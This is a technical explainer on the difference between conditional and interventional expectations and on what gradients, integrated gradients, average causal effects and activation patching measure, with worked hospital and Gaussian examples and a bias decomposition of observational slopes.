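# Interventional and conditional expectations in explanation methods: why observational derivatives need not estimate causal effects

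## Observing a value and setting it

An explanation method scores the inputs of a predictive model. For a model that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack from a medical record, it might give blood pressure a high score and height a low one, meaning that blood pressure mattered more to the estimate. People who use these attribution scores often treat them as causal effects, concluding that a drug that lowers blood pressure would lower the risk by a matching amount. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on an older distinction from statistics and the theory of causation, between observing that a variable has some value and setting the variable to that value.

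*Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (Detommaso, Brückner and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the distinction with raincoats. Someone who sees people wearing raincoats can safely predict that the streets are wet, since rain causes both. Making everybody put on a raincoat would not affect the streets, so the best forecast would then be the usual share of days on which they are wet. A prediction rule based on seeing raincoats in one town can also fail in another, because people in windy regions may wear them in sunshine and people in warm regions may prefer umbrellas.

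Two averages express the difference between observing a value and setting it. Let X be the variable of interest and Y the outcome. The conditional expectation, E[Y | X = x], is the average of Y among the cases in which X happened to equal x. The interventional expectation, E[Y | do(X = x)], is the average Y would have if someone set X to x for every case. When Y is a yes-or-no variable coded as 1 or 0, its average is the probability that Y = 1. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *The Effects of Interventions* that conditioning only narrows attention to some of the cases, while intervening changes the system.

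An insurer who wants to know whether 16-year-old drivers have more accidents than 18-year-olds needs only conditional expectations. A legislator who wants to know whether raising the driving age by two years would prevent deaths needs interventional expectations. The older drivers may crash less only because they have driven for longer, in which case raising the driving age would just postpone the inexperience. Hardt and Recht (2021) use these two questions in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* to show how similar such questions can sound.

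### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Records of past cases are enough to estimate a conditional expectation. An interventional one also requires some account of how the variables come by their values, and a structural causal model is such an account in exact form. Hardt and Recht suggest thinking of it as a short computer program. The program goes through the variables in order and gives each a value by an assignment

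X_i := f_i(P_i, U_i),

where P_i stands for the variables that directly influence X_i (its parents) and U_i is a random noise term covering everything the model leaves unexplained. The noise terms are independent of one another. One run of the program produces one case, and many runs produce a population. The causal graph of the model is a drawing of the same thing with the formulas left out: a dot for each variable and an arrow to it from each of its parents. The usual theory assumes that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

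The sign ":=" marks an assignment, which runs in one direction only, whereas an ordinary equation can be rearranged. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that anyone can rewrite "symptom = β × disease + noise" with the disease alone on the left, as if the symptom produced it. Pearl also stresses that the substantive claims in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow asserts that there is no direct effect, while drawing one only allows for an effect whose size is still to be found.

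The operation do(X = x) edits the program by replacing the assignment for X with the constant x and leaving every other assignment alone. The program is then run again. In a chain where A is random, B := A + noise, and C := 2B, setting do(B = 7) makes C always 14, while A keeps the values it would have had anyway because nothing upstream of B has changed. On the graph, the same edit deletes the arrows that point into B and keeps those that leave it. This example comes from *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026), which contains a computer-checked proof that replacing assignments with constants removes exactly the dependencies that deleting the arrows removes. The agreement covers only dependencies. Since do(B = 7) and do(B = 8) leave identical graphs, the sizes of effects have to come from the equations or from data.

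### A binary example

Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients. Let Z = 1 mean high risk, X = 1 an intensive treatment and Y = 1 a complication. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) uses the example of doctors who reserve an intensive treatment for their riskiest patients to explain why observed and interventional results diverge. The model has three assignments.

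- Z is a fair coin.
- X equals 1 with probability 0.8 if Z = 1, and with probability 0.2 if Z = 0.
- Y equals 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.5Z.

Under the last assignment, the treatment raises the chance of a complication by 0.2 for every patient, and being high-risk raises it by 0.5. The counts for 1,000 typical patients are as follows.

| Risk (Z) | Treatment (X) | Patients | Complications (Y = 1) | Share |
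|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 320 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |

An analyst who simply compares treated with untreated patients finds complications in 350 of the 500 treated (a rate of 0.7) and 100 of the 500 untreated (0.2), an observed difference of 0.5.

If we instead set the treatment so that all 1,000 patients receive it, the complication rate is 0.8 among the 500 high-risk patients and 0.3 among the 500 low-risk patients. That makes 400 + 150 = 550 complications, an overall rate of 0.55. If nobody receives it, the rates are 0.6 and 0.1, which makes 300 + 50 = 350 complications, an overall rate of 0.35. The interventional difference is 0.2, which equals the coefficient of X in the assignment for Y.

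The other 0.3 comes from the difference in risk between the two groups. Four in five treated patients are high-risk, against one in five untreated patients, and high risk adds 0.5 to the probability of a complication, so the groups would differ by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 even if the treatment had no effect. Z is a confounder, a common cause of X and Y. The observed difference is the sum of an effect of 0.2 and a bias of 0.3. Detommaso and colleagues split the slope of a conditional expectation in the same way when X varies continuously.

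Confounding can account for an entire association. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, give a minimal example in which X and Y are both exact copies of Z. Observing X then reveals Y exactly, even though setting X has no effect on Y.

### The back-door formula

The arithmetic of the example gives a general formula once the steps are written out. Start with the observed average. Among patients with X = x there are some of each risk level, so their average is a weighted one:

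E[Y | X = x] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · p(z | x).

The sum runs over the values of Z, and p(z | x) is the share of patients with X = x who have Z = z. For the treated, the sum is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.7.

What does do(X = x) change in that expression? Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's derivation rests on two things that stay put. The assignment for Z is untouched, so the hospital still has half its patients at each risk level. The assignment for Y is untouched too, so a treated high-risk patient has the same 0.8 chance of a complication whether a doctor chose the treatment or an experimenter imposed it. Only the link from Z to X has gone. Once everybody has the same X, the patients with X = x are simply all the patients, and the share of them with Z = z is the overall share p(z). Hence

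E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · p(z),

and for the treated this is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The two formulas differ only in that one weights the risk groups by p(z) and the other by p(z | x). The averages within each risk group are the same in both, so the whole gap between 0.5 and 0.2 comes from the weights. The formula with p(z) is the back-door adjustment formula. Its right-hand side contains no do-operator, so anyone with the table of counts can compute it without running an experiment. In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so p(z | x) equals p(z) and comparing treated and untreated people directly gives the causal answer.

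The wrong weights can reverse the sign of an effect as well as inflate it. In a hypothetical drug study by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, pooling men and women makes the drug look harmful. Weighting the results for each sex by its share of the whole population gives a recovery rate of about 0.83 with the drug and 0.78 without it, a benefit of 5 percentage points.

### Which variables to adjust for

Comparing like with like on more variables can make an estimate of a causal effect worse, as the table above can show. Suppose the same 1,000 rows came from a hospital where a coin toss decides the treatment X, and Z records whether the patient's blood pressure was high afterwards. The treatment raises the chance of high blood pressure from 0.2 to 0.8. Every count in the table stays the same, but the arrow now points from X to Z, so setting X also changes Z. The effect of the treatment is the full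 0.5, of which 0.2 is direct and 0.3 passes through blood pressure. Z is now a mediator, a variable on a causal path from X to Y, and an analyst who adjusted for it would report only the direct 0.2.

So the same data give 0.2 under one graph and 0.5 under the other. No amount of additional data of the same kind would show which is right, because deciding between them requires knowledge of how the hospital works.

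The third and least intuitive arrangement is a collider, a variable that two others both influence, as in X → Z ← Y. A collider creates no association between X and Y by itself, but selecting cases by its value does. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently and we learn that at least one landed tails. Three equally likely results remain. The first coin must then be tails if the second is heads, but has only an even chance of being tails if the second is tails. Hardt and Recht note the same problem in hospital data. When either of two unrelated diseases is enough to get a person admitted, the diseases become negatively correlated among inpatients.

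The back-door criterion turns all this into a rule for choosing an adjustment set, meaning the variables that play the part of Z in the formula. A back-door path is any route between X and Y, following arrows in either direction, that begins with an arrow pointing into X. The formula gives the causal answer if the set satisfies two conditions:

- It contains nothing that X influences, directly or indirectly.
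- It blocks every back-door path.

The set blocks a path if it includes a non-collider on the path, or if the path contains a collider and the set includes neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. The set need not include the common cause. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a drug study that failed to record patients' socioeconomic status, which affects both who takes the drug and how much people weigh, and weight affects recovery. If status affects recovery only through weight, adjusting for weight is enough.

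That condition is an assumption about the causal graph. Stith and colleagues say the corresponding assumption, that no confounding remains after adjustment, cannot be tested in practice.

### What an explanation method takes in and returns

An explanation method starts from a trained model, a function f that turns a list of features x into a number f(x), the model's output. Most methods also take a case to explain and a reference input or data set to compare it with. They return an attribution score for each feature, or a curve. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. A partial dependence plot shows, for each value of one feature, the average output when the analyst writes that value into every row of the data and leaves the other features unchanged. A Shapley value is the change in output when a feature is added, averaged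 over every order in which the features could be added one at a time. Computing it requires a rule for handling the features not yet added. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) trace a disagreement over that rule to the same choice of weights as in the hospital example, p(z) or p(z | x).

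## Effects on a model's output and effects on the outcome it predicts

In an explanation of a model, the statement that blood pressure "has an effect" could mean that entering a different blood pressure changes the estimated risk, or that changing a patient's blood pressure changes the chance of a heart attack. The first effect can occur without the second. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. The model relies on symptoms, so a visitor who takes cough drops may be classified as healthy. The visitor is still just as infected, because the symptoms are a consequence of the infection.

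König and colleagues use the example to criticize existing methods of algorithmic recourse, which advise people on what to change to get a better decision. Those methods search for changes that alter the model's output. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also warns that such advice may help people game a model without improving their actual qualifications. Effects on the output are still useful to a person who wants to contest a decision and needs to know what the model based it on. König and colleagues argue that an explanation for this purpose has to be true to the model.

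### True features and the copies a model receives

Janzing and colleagues keep the two kinds of effect apart with a simple device. They give separate names to the true feature of an object, X̃_j, and to the copy of it that someone feeds to the algorithm, X_j. For a patient, X̃_j might be the pressure in the arteries and X_j the number in the record. Normally the two are equal, but a person at the keyboard can overwrite the number and leave the patient alone. An effect on the output is the effect of doing that. (A concept such as the tone of a letter has no single copy to overwrite, which makes its effect harder to define.)

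In the causal graph, an arrow runs from each true feature to its copy, and another from each copy to the output. The true features may influence one another in any way, and the outcome may be a cause of some of them, as an infection is of a cough. None of this matters for the calculation, because the world reaches the output only through the copies. Suppose an analyst sets the copies in a group T to the values x_T, and let R be the group of remaining inputs. Overwriting X_T deletes the arrows that led into it and leaves X_R with the joint distribution it had before. Hence

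E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_R)].

Janzing and colleagues call the right-hand side the marginal expectation, which is the average output when T is set to the chosen values and the other inputs vary as they usually do, without conditioning on x_T. The back-door formula gives the same result. Every back-door path from an overwritten copy runs through the true features and then through one of the other copies, so the other copies form an adjustment set. The only causal knowledge required is that the inputs cause the output, which anyone with the program already knows. Janzing and colleagues then apply the formula to Shapley values.

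The two hospitals in the earlier example show how much the treatment's effect on a model's output can differ from its effect on the outcome. Z was a cause of the treatment X in one hospital and an effect of X in the other, but both hospitals produced the same table of counts, so training on it would give the same model for both. If the model receives X and Z and fits the data perfectly, it is f(x, z) = 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.5z. If it receives only X, it is f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. The table below shows how much each quantity changes when X goes from 0 to 1.

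| What Z is | Output, model with X and Z | Output, model with X only | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level, a cause of X | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Blood pressure, an effect of X | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Running the models confirms that both output columns are correct. Each model matches the outcome in one hospital but not in the other, and it is impossible to tell from the models alone which hospital that is.

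### Gradients as interventions on an input

At an input x, the gradient for feature i is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of

[f(x_1, …, x_i + ε, …, x_n) − f(x_1, …, x_i, …, x_n)] / ε.

The two terms come from running the same program twice, changing one input and keeping the others at their recorded values. The comparison doesn't use other cases in which x_i happened to be larger, so there is no second group of cases that could differ in some other way. Backpropagation gives the same number without the second run by applying the chain rule backwards through the network's layers. A gradient is therefore already interventional with respect to the output. Correlations among the features influenced which f training produced, but they don't affect the gradient once f is fixed.

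In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) change one input, hold the others at their values for a particular case, and call the resulting change in output an individual causal effect. The gradient is that effect per unit of change in the input, for a very small change.

Holding the other inputs fixed may be the wrong comparison for effects on the outcome, even if f predicts as well as any model could. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In reality, status influences education and job role, so a change in status would change them too. An ordinary network has no connections from one input to another, so its gradient for status leaves out any effect that passes through education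 or job role.

Reddy and colleagues therefore add connections among the inputs and train them to reproduce the downstream features. Unlike computing the gradient of the output, this requires at least a partial causal graph of the real features and the assumption that the graph has no unobserved confounders.

### The average causal effect of an input neuron

Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the whole trained network as a structural causal model, in which each neuron gets its value by an assignment from the neurons in the layer before. Substituting the assignments into one another removes the hidden layers and leaves a single formula for the output in terms of the inputs. They then define the attribution of input i at the value α as

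ACE_i(α) = E[f(X) | do(X_i = α)] − baseline_i,

where ACE stands for average causal effect. The baseline is the average of the first term over the whole range of the feature, with every value of α equally likely. If the setting of an input makes no difference to the average output, its score is zero at every α.

The first term is the height of a partial dependence plot at α. Computing it exactly takes one run for every row of the training data, at every value of α, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation. Let μ be the average input, with its i-th entry replaced by α. Near μ, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the network by a constant, a slope term and a curvature term. The slope term vanishes on averaging, because deviations from a mean average to zero. What remains is

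E[f(X) | do(X_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σ_j Σ_k H_jk C_jk.

H contains the second derivatives of f at μ, and C contains the covariances of the inputs, with the row and column for input i set to zero because that input no longer varies. A further shortcut for the curvature term reduced the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Finally, fitting a polynomial through the results for several values of α gives a curve for the feature.

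Chattopadhyay and colleagues take the means and covariances of the other inputs directly from the training data, which is valid only if setting X_i leaves the distribution of those inputs unchanged. They therefore allow inputs to share hidden causes, as neighbouring pixels do, but not to cause one another. The copies that Janzing and colleagues introduce meet this condition automatically. The condition fails when a recurrent network receives its own output as its next input, so in that case Chattopadhyay and colleagues rerun the sequences after each intervention.

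The expansion also assumes smooth activation functions, but the network in their first experiment, on measurements of iris flowers, used ReLU units. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has a kink at zero, which can make the approximation inaccurate. For example, let f = max(0, x₁ + x₂), let x₂ be 1 or −1 equally often, and set x₁ to 0.5. The true average output is (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75. At x₂ = 0, its mean, the output is 0.5 and the second derivative is zero, so the approximation gives 0.5.

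Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that gradients are biased by the values of the other inputs. They give the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (5, 1000), where the gradient is 1000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, although in their view x₂ contributes more to the output of 5,000. The gradient for x₁ depends on x₂ because the function does, not because of confounding. If x₁ rises by one while x₂ stays at 1000, the output does rise by 1000.

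Averaging over x₂ can hide an influence of x₁ that a gradient would show. If x₂ has a mean of zero, the average causal effect of x₁ is zero at every α, even though changing x₁ changes the output whenever x₂ is not zero.

One of their experiments distinguishes inputs that predict an outcome from inputs that affect a model's output. They generated sequences in which the first three values indicated the class, lying near 1 for one class and near −1 for the other, and the rest were noise. A recurrent network learned the task with 98.94% accuracy. Their method gave the third value a score of zero, while integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a line, gave it 0.2. When they replaced the third value with noise in a million test sequences, no predictions changed. Replacing the first value changed 1,956 predictions. The third value therefore carried information about the outcome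 but did not affect the network's predictions. However, the test measured only changes in predicted class, and integrated gradients also includes gradients at inputs unlike any in the data.

### Integrated gradients as averaged causal effects

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input b, often all zeros, and scores feature i of an input x as

(x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt,

where t moves the input along a straight line from b to x. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, obtain a causal reading by writing out the derivative as a limit. At each point on the line, it is the individual causal effect of raising input i slightly while the other inputs stay at their values for that point. The method averages these effects along the line and multiplies the average by the distance that feature i has moved.

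This reading also explains another of Chattopadhyay and colleagues' examples. For f(a, b) = ab with a baseline of (2, 2), integrated gradients gives a score of about 3.5 to a at the input (3, 5), and about 51 at (3, 100). Raising a by one raises the output by b, which averages 3.5 on the path from the baseline to (3, 5) and 51 on the path to (3, 100). So both scores are correct averages of effects on the output, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues find them misleading because a equals 3 at both inputs. Most of the effects averaged are at points that need not resemble any real case.

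A single score can still fail to show what a hidden unit computes. Geiger and colleagues construct a network that adds four numbers. Given 3, 4, 5 and 2, one hidden unit computes 3 + 4 and another computes 5 + 2. Integrated gradients gives both units a score of 7, although they add different numbers.

### Setting an activation and correlating it with the output

The hidden units in that example have activations, the values that a network computes between input and output. Researchers can set these as well. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt and save an activation, then run the model on a different prompt and overwrite the corresponding activation with the saved one. The later layers then compute the output using the replaced value. Any change in the output is a causal effect of the overwriting. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) applies this method to attention heads, the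 components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Intact prompts list pairs of opposites such as "hot" and "cold", and corrupted prompts list mismatched pairs. A head's score is the rise in the probability of the right answer when the head's average activation from intact prompts replaces its activation in a corrupted prompt.

An easier approach is to record activations and outputs over many prompts and look for correlations. But an activation in layer 10 and the final output both depend on layers 1 to 9, which play the same role as Z in the hospital example. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses some requests. An activation that accurately predicts refusals may cause them, or an earlier layer may encode another concept that causes both the activation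 and the refusals. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the activation, but not by collecting more recordings of the same kind.

In an extreme case from Geiger and colleagues, a network receives i, j and k and returns their sum. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds i + j + k and a third holds k, but only the unit with the full sum has a non-zero weight in the output. A probe (a small model trained to read information from activations) recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit, yet overwriting that unit doesn't change the network's output.

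They found a milder version in BERT, a language model they had trained to judge how one sentence relates to another. Probes detected the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but interventions showed that this information affected the model's answer at only a few of those locations.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's caution that a patching result is evidence of a causal contribution under a specified setup, not a full account of the model's algorithm. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the patched state may be unlike any the model normally produces, and one patch may change several correlated variables together.

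Patching is also slow, since each location needs its own run. Researchers often replace it with attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient at an activation by the size of the intended change. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods in models that control robots. The methods' results had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which was not statistically significant. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) likewise describes gradients as a sometimes unreliable approximation to interventions. The methods can disagree because a gradient is exact for a very small change, while a patch is usually a large one. Confounding does not explain the disagreement, since both methods intervene.

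### A proof for medical vision-language models

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, make the argument about correlation formally for models that answer questions about medical images. They study what happens when a misleading sentence overrides a correct reading of the image. An X-ray clearly shows pneumonia, for instance, but the text says that the patient reported no cough, and the model answers that there is no pneumonia. To find the attention heads responsible, one might rank them by how active they are. Zhu and colleagues reply that, for a head with activation A,

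E[output | A = a] = E[output | do(A = a)] + bias,

where the bias comes from an unobserved variable that influences both the head and the output. Their remedy is to overwrite the head's activation with the one from a clean run, which has the same image and question but no misleading sentence. They offer a proof that this removes the bias. The conclusion is right, but the proof does not establish it as written.

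The first difficulty is the unobserved variable, which Zhu and colleagues say includes visual ambiguity and overlap in wording and cannot be measured directly. But *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) notes that the external variables of a deterministic network are just the properties of the given input, plus any deliberate randomness. Here the input is the image and the text, which the researchers have. The equations in *CRAFT* also include no direct effect of the unobserved variable on the output, so the back-door path in the proof is not in the model. The model does contain another path, which runs from the head back to earlier layers and then through other heads to the output. This path is a better reason for intervening than an unmeasurable confounder, because blocking it by holding the previous layer fixed would leave the head's activation with only one possible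 value and the analyst with nothing to compare.

The proof also treats the clean activation as a constant, but the activation varies from case to case because it comes from the same image and question as the run it is inserted into. An ambiguous image can therefore affect both the activation and the rest of the run. The result still holds because, for each case, the researchers compare two runs with the same image, question and misleading sentence, which differ only in what was done to one head. The difference between the two outputs is an individual causal effect, and averaging such effects over cases introduces no confounding.

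Zhu and colleagues call the result a controlled direct effect, which normally means an effect measured with the mediators held fixed. Here the later layers can change in response to the swap, so it measures the head's total effect on the output. If the misleading sentence is treated as the cause, the head is a mediator, and the swap measures an effect that passes through it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* calls its similar score a "causal indirect effect".

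To score individual heads, Zhu and colleagues set the activation almost to zero instead of swapping it, and describe this as a special case of the swap. Both are interventions, but they measure different effects. If a head adds 3 points to the score of the wrong answer whether or not the misleading sentence is there, swapping in its clean activation changes nothing, while setting it to zero removes all 3 points.

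The experimental results do not depend on the proof. In one test, with the misleading sentence placed before the question, the model Hulu-Med 4B gave the misleading answer 44.62% of the time. Suppressing six selected heads out of 1,152 reduced this to 14.36%, while suppressing six random heads reduced it only to 40.77%. The selected heads therefore affect the model's answers, but they do not affect whether a patient has pneumonia. Suppressing them also lowered accuracy to 96.41% on clean versions of the questions, all of which the model had originally answered correctly.

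## The slope of a conditional mean, split into effect and bias

Tall fathers tend to have tall children. Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, fits a line to one set of family records and finds that the father's height accounts for about 7.5% of the variance in the heights of adult children. Cox adds that the line is not evidence that a father's height affects his children's. If tall men tend to marry tall women, and only the mother's height affects the children's, the line will still slope upwards.

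For a continuous variable such as height, the counterpart of the observed difference in the hospital example is the observational derivative, the slope of E[Y | X = x] as a function of x. Detommaso and colleagues prove that this derivative is also the sum of an effect and a bias, using only the product rule and one fact about logarithms.

### Deriving the split

Let O be the covariates that an analyst records and holds at a value o, and let U be everything else that influences Y, including random noise. Suppose for now that X does not influence O. The assignment for Y is then Y := g(X, O, U). The derivative ∂g/∂x, which economists call the structural derivative, is the rate at which Y would change for a single case if someone changed X and left O and U alone.

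The conditional expectation is the average of g over the hidden causes that occur among cases with X = x and O = o:

E[Y | x, o] = ∫ g(x, o, u) · p(u | x, o) du.

The value x appears twice on the right. The outcome of a case with given hidden causes depends on x through g, and the share of cases with those hidden causes depends on x through p. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

∂/∂x E[Y | x, o] = ∫ (∂g/∂x) · p(u | x, o) du + ∫ g · (∂p(u | x, o)/∂x) du.

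The first integral is already an average over the cases at x. The second becomes one too, because the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so that ∂p/∂x = p · ∂log p/∂x. Hence

∂/∂x E[Y | x, o] = E[∂g/∂x | x, o] + E[g · ∂log p(U | x, o)/∂x | x, o].

The first term is the causal derivative, averaged over the cases with X = x and O = o. The second is the bias, which arises because the mix of hidden causes shifts as x changes. If only mothers' heights mattered in Cox's example, the first term would be zero and the second would be the whole slope, since taller fathers would be paired with taller mothers. The proof assumes that g and p are smooth in x and that differentiation and integration can be swapped.

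This causal derivative describes only the cases observed at x, whereas the slope of E[Y | do(X = x)] averages the structural derivative over the whole population. The two can differ even when the bias term is zero. If doctors give large doses to the patients who respond most strongly, an extra milligram does more for the patients now on a large dose than it would for the average patient on the same dose. Removing the bias from the observed slope at a large dose gives the effect for the patients now on that dose.

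### The bias as a covariance

Statisticians call the derivative of a log density a score. Here the score is positive for hidden causes that become more common as x rises and negative for those that become rarer. Probabilities always add up to one, so the gains and losses cancel and the average score among the cases at x is zero. The average product of two quantities is their covariance when one of them has a mean of zero, and so

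bias = Cov(g, ∂log p(U | x, o)/∂x), taken among the cases with X = x and O = o.

The bias is positive if the kinds of case that become more common as x rises are also the kinds with higher outcomes.

Detommaso and colleagues then replace p(U | x, o) with the joint density p(U, x, o). The logarithms of the two differ by log p(x, o), which is the same for every value of U and so has no covariance with anything. The change is useful in practice because the conditional density contains a normalising constant that depends on x and is often hard to compute. If X does not influence O, one more step is possible. The only part of the joint density that then involves x is p(x | U, o), so the score reduces to ∂log p(x | U, o)/∂x, which describes how the hidden causes influence X. A hidden cause therefore contributes to the bias only if it is related to X as well as to Y. (The exact conditions for a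 bias of zero are a matter of the causal graph.)

The identity also covers the case where an analyst holds the wrong variable fixed. Suppose V is a mediator, with V := αX + U_V and Y := βX + γV + noise. The full effect of X is β + αγ. Among cases with V = v, U_V must equal v − αx, so it changes by −α for each unit increase in x. This adds a bias of −αγ to the full effect and leaves a slope of β, which is only the direct effect. In the hospital where the treatment raised blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure gave 0.2 instead of 0.5 for the same reason.

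Holding a collider fixed can distort the slope more. Let Y := X + U_Y and V := X + Y + U_V, with standard normal noise. The effect of X on Y is 1. Among cases with the same V, a higher X requires a lower U_Y + U_V, and the formula of Detommaso and colleagues gives a bias of −1. This bias cancels the effect, so the slope is zero.

When the analyst holds a mediator fixed, the density of U_V collapses to a spike with no ordinary derivative. Detommaso and colleagues derive another version of the bias that avoids this problem and that software can evaluate by automatic differentiation, the technique behind neural network training. (Anyone who wants to use it should copy it from the proof in their appendix, because the formula in the main text has lost its minus sign.)

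The method was tested on simulated patients who take statins to prevent cardiovascular disease. The bias was very large when the analysis included no covariates, and centred on zero when it included age, cholesterol before treatment, frailty and diabetes. Adding severe headaches, which both the drug and the disease can cause, brought back some bias, and adding cholesterol after treatment brought back less. An analysis that included only headaches and cholesterol after treatment had all three kinds of bias, which partly offset one another.

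### The same split for two groups

Detommaso and colleagues relate their result to a well-known formula for comparing two values of X. Write Y_x for the outcome that a case would have if someone set X to x. Then

E[Y | x′] − E[Y | x] = E[Y_x′ − Y_x | X = x′] + (E[Y_x | X = x′] − E[Y_x | X = x]).

The first term on the right is the effect on the treated, the cases that had X = x′. The bracketed term is the baseline difference, the gap that would separate the two groups if both had X = x.

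In the first hospital, 80% of the treated patients are high-risk. Without treatment, their complication rate would have been 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The actual rate was 0.7, so the effect on the treated is 0.2. The untreated patients had a rate of 0.2, so the baseline difference is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If we set x′ = x + h in this formula, divide both sides by h and let h shrink to zero, we get the formula for slopes.

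An analyst could equally well start from the effect on the untreated and compare the groups as they would be if both had X = x′. For two distant values of X, this can change both the effect and the bias. For a slope, the choice makes no difference because the two groups converge as h shrinks.

### A Gaussian example

Let U and e be independent standard normal variables, and let

X := U + e, Y := X − 3U + noise.

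Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit in every case, so the causal derivative is +1 whichever cases we average over. U raises X and lowers Y.

Half the variance of X comes from U and half from e. When we observe X = x, the best guess is therefore that U contributed half of it, so E[U | X = x] = x/2. The conditional expectation of Y is

E[Y | X = x] = x − 3 · (x/2) = −0.5x,

and the observational derivative is −0.5. Cases at X = 2 have an average outcome one unit lower than cases at X = 0. The difference in X itself adds 2, but the average of U is higher by 1, which takes away 3.

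The covariance formula gives the same answer. Given U = u, X is normal with mean u and variance 1, so its log density is −(x − u)²/2 plus a constant, and the score is u − x. Among cases with X = x the only part of g related to that score is −3U, so

bias = Cov(−3U, U − x | X = x) = −3 · Var(U | X) = −3 · ½ = −1.5,

and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the analyst can also record U and hold it fixed, E[Y | x, u] = x − 3u, whose slope in x is +1.

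The bias in the slope can be small even when a feature and a confounder are highly correlated. For X := αU + e and Y := βX + γU + noise, Detommaso and colleagues find a bias of γα/(1 + α²). With γ = −3, the size of the bias is greatest at α = 1, the case above, and falls as U's influence on X grows further. At α = 10, X and U are almost perfectly correlated, but U rises by only about 0.1 on average for each one-unit rise in X, so the bias is about −0.3.

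### A precise estimate with the wrong sign

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, simulated a similar system in which the confounder P determines almost all of the feature Z:

Z := P + 0.1 · noise, Y := 2Z − 3P + 0.1 · noise.

The structural response of Y to Z is +2. When Z is one unit higher, P is higher by an average of 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the bias is about −2.97 and the slope of the conditional mean is −0.9703. Nee and colleagues ran the simulation 400 times. Each run had 400 observational cases and 400 cases in which they set Z at random, and they estimated the slope in three ways.

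| Method | Mean slope | Standard deviation over 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Observational data, ignoring P | −0.9699 | 0.0160 |
| Observational data, adjusting for P | 2.0017 | 0.0504 |
| Randomised Z, ignoring P | 1.9941 | 0.1532 |

Fitting a line in Z alone to the observational data is the only method that gets the sign wrong, but it is also the most precise. Its spread is almost ten times smaller than that of the randomised experiment, and it accounts for about 90% of the variance in Y. This is because P and Z move together in the observational data, so the line captures most of P's effect on Y and leaves little scatter. Randomising Z breaks that link, so P's influence becomes noise around the correct slope. Adjusting for P removes that noise, but the slope must then be estimated from the small part of Z that varies independently of P. More observational data would only shrink the Z-only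 method's error bars around the wrong slope, −0.97.

Nee and colleagues chose the simulation's equations, so its results do not indicate how often signs reverse in practice. They do show that a narrow confidence interval and a good fit are not evidence that the bias is small.

They also describe two systems that, like the two hospitals, produce identical observational data. Z influences Y in the first system, and Y influences Z in the second. The slope of Y on Z is the same in both, but it is entirely effect in the first and entirely bias in the second.

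### Earlier versions in econometrics

Economists had most of these pieces before 2021, under other names. Their standard example is schooling. People with more education earn more, but ability may raise both education and wages. If the effects are linear and ability U adds δ to the (log) wage per unit, the slope of wages on schooling X exceeds the true return by

δ · Cov(X, U)/Var(X).

This is the omitted-variable bias of introductory textbooks. In the Gaussian example it equals −3 × ½ = −1.5. *Identification of average effects under magnitude and sign restrictions on confounding* (Chalak, 2019) extends the formula to nonlinear effects that vary between units. It characterises the difference between the slope of the regression function and the average structural derivative among units at x, which is the effect term above.

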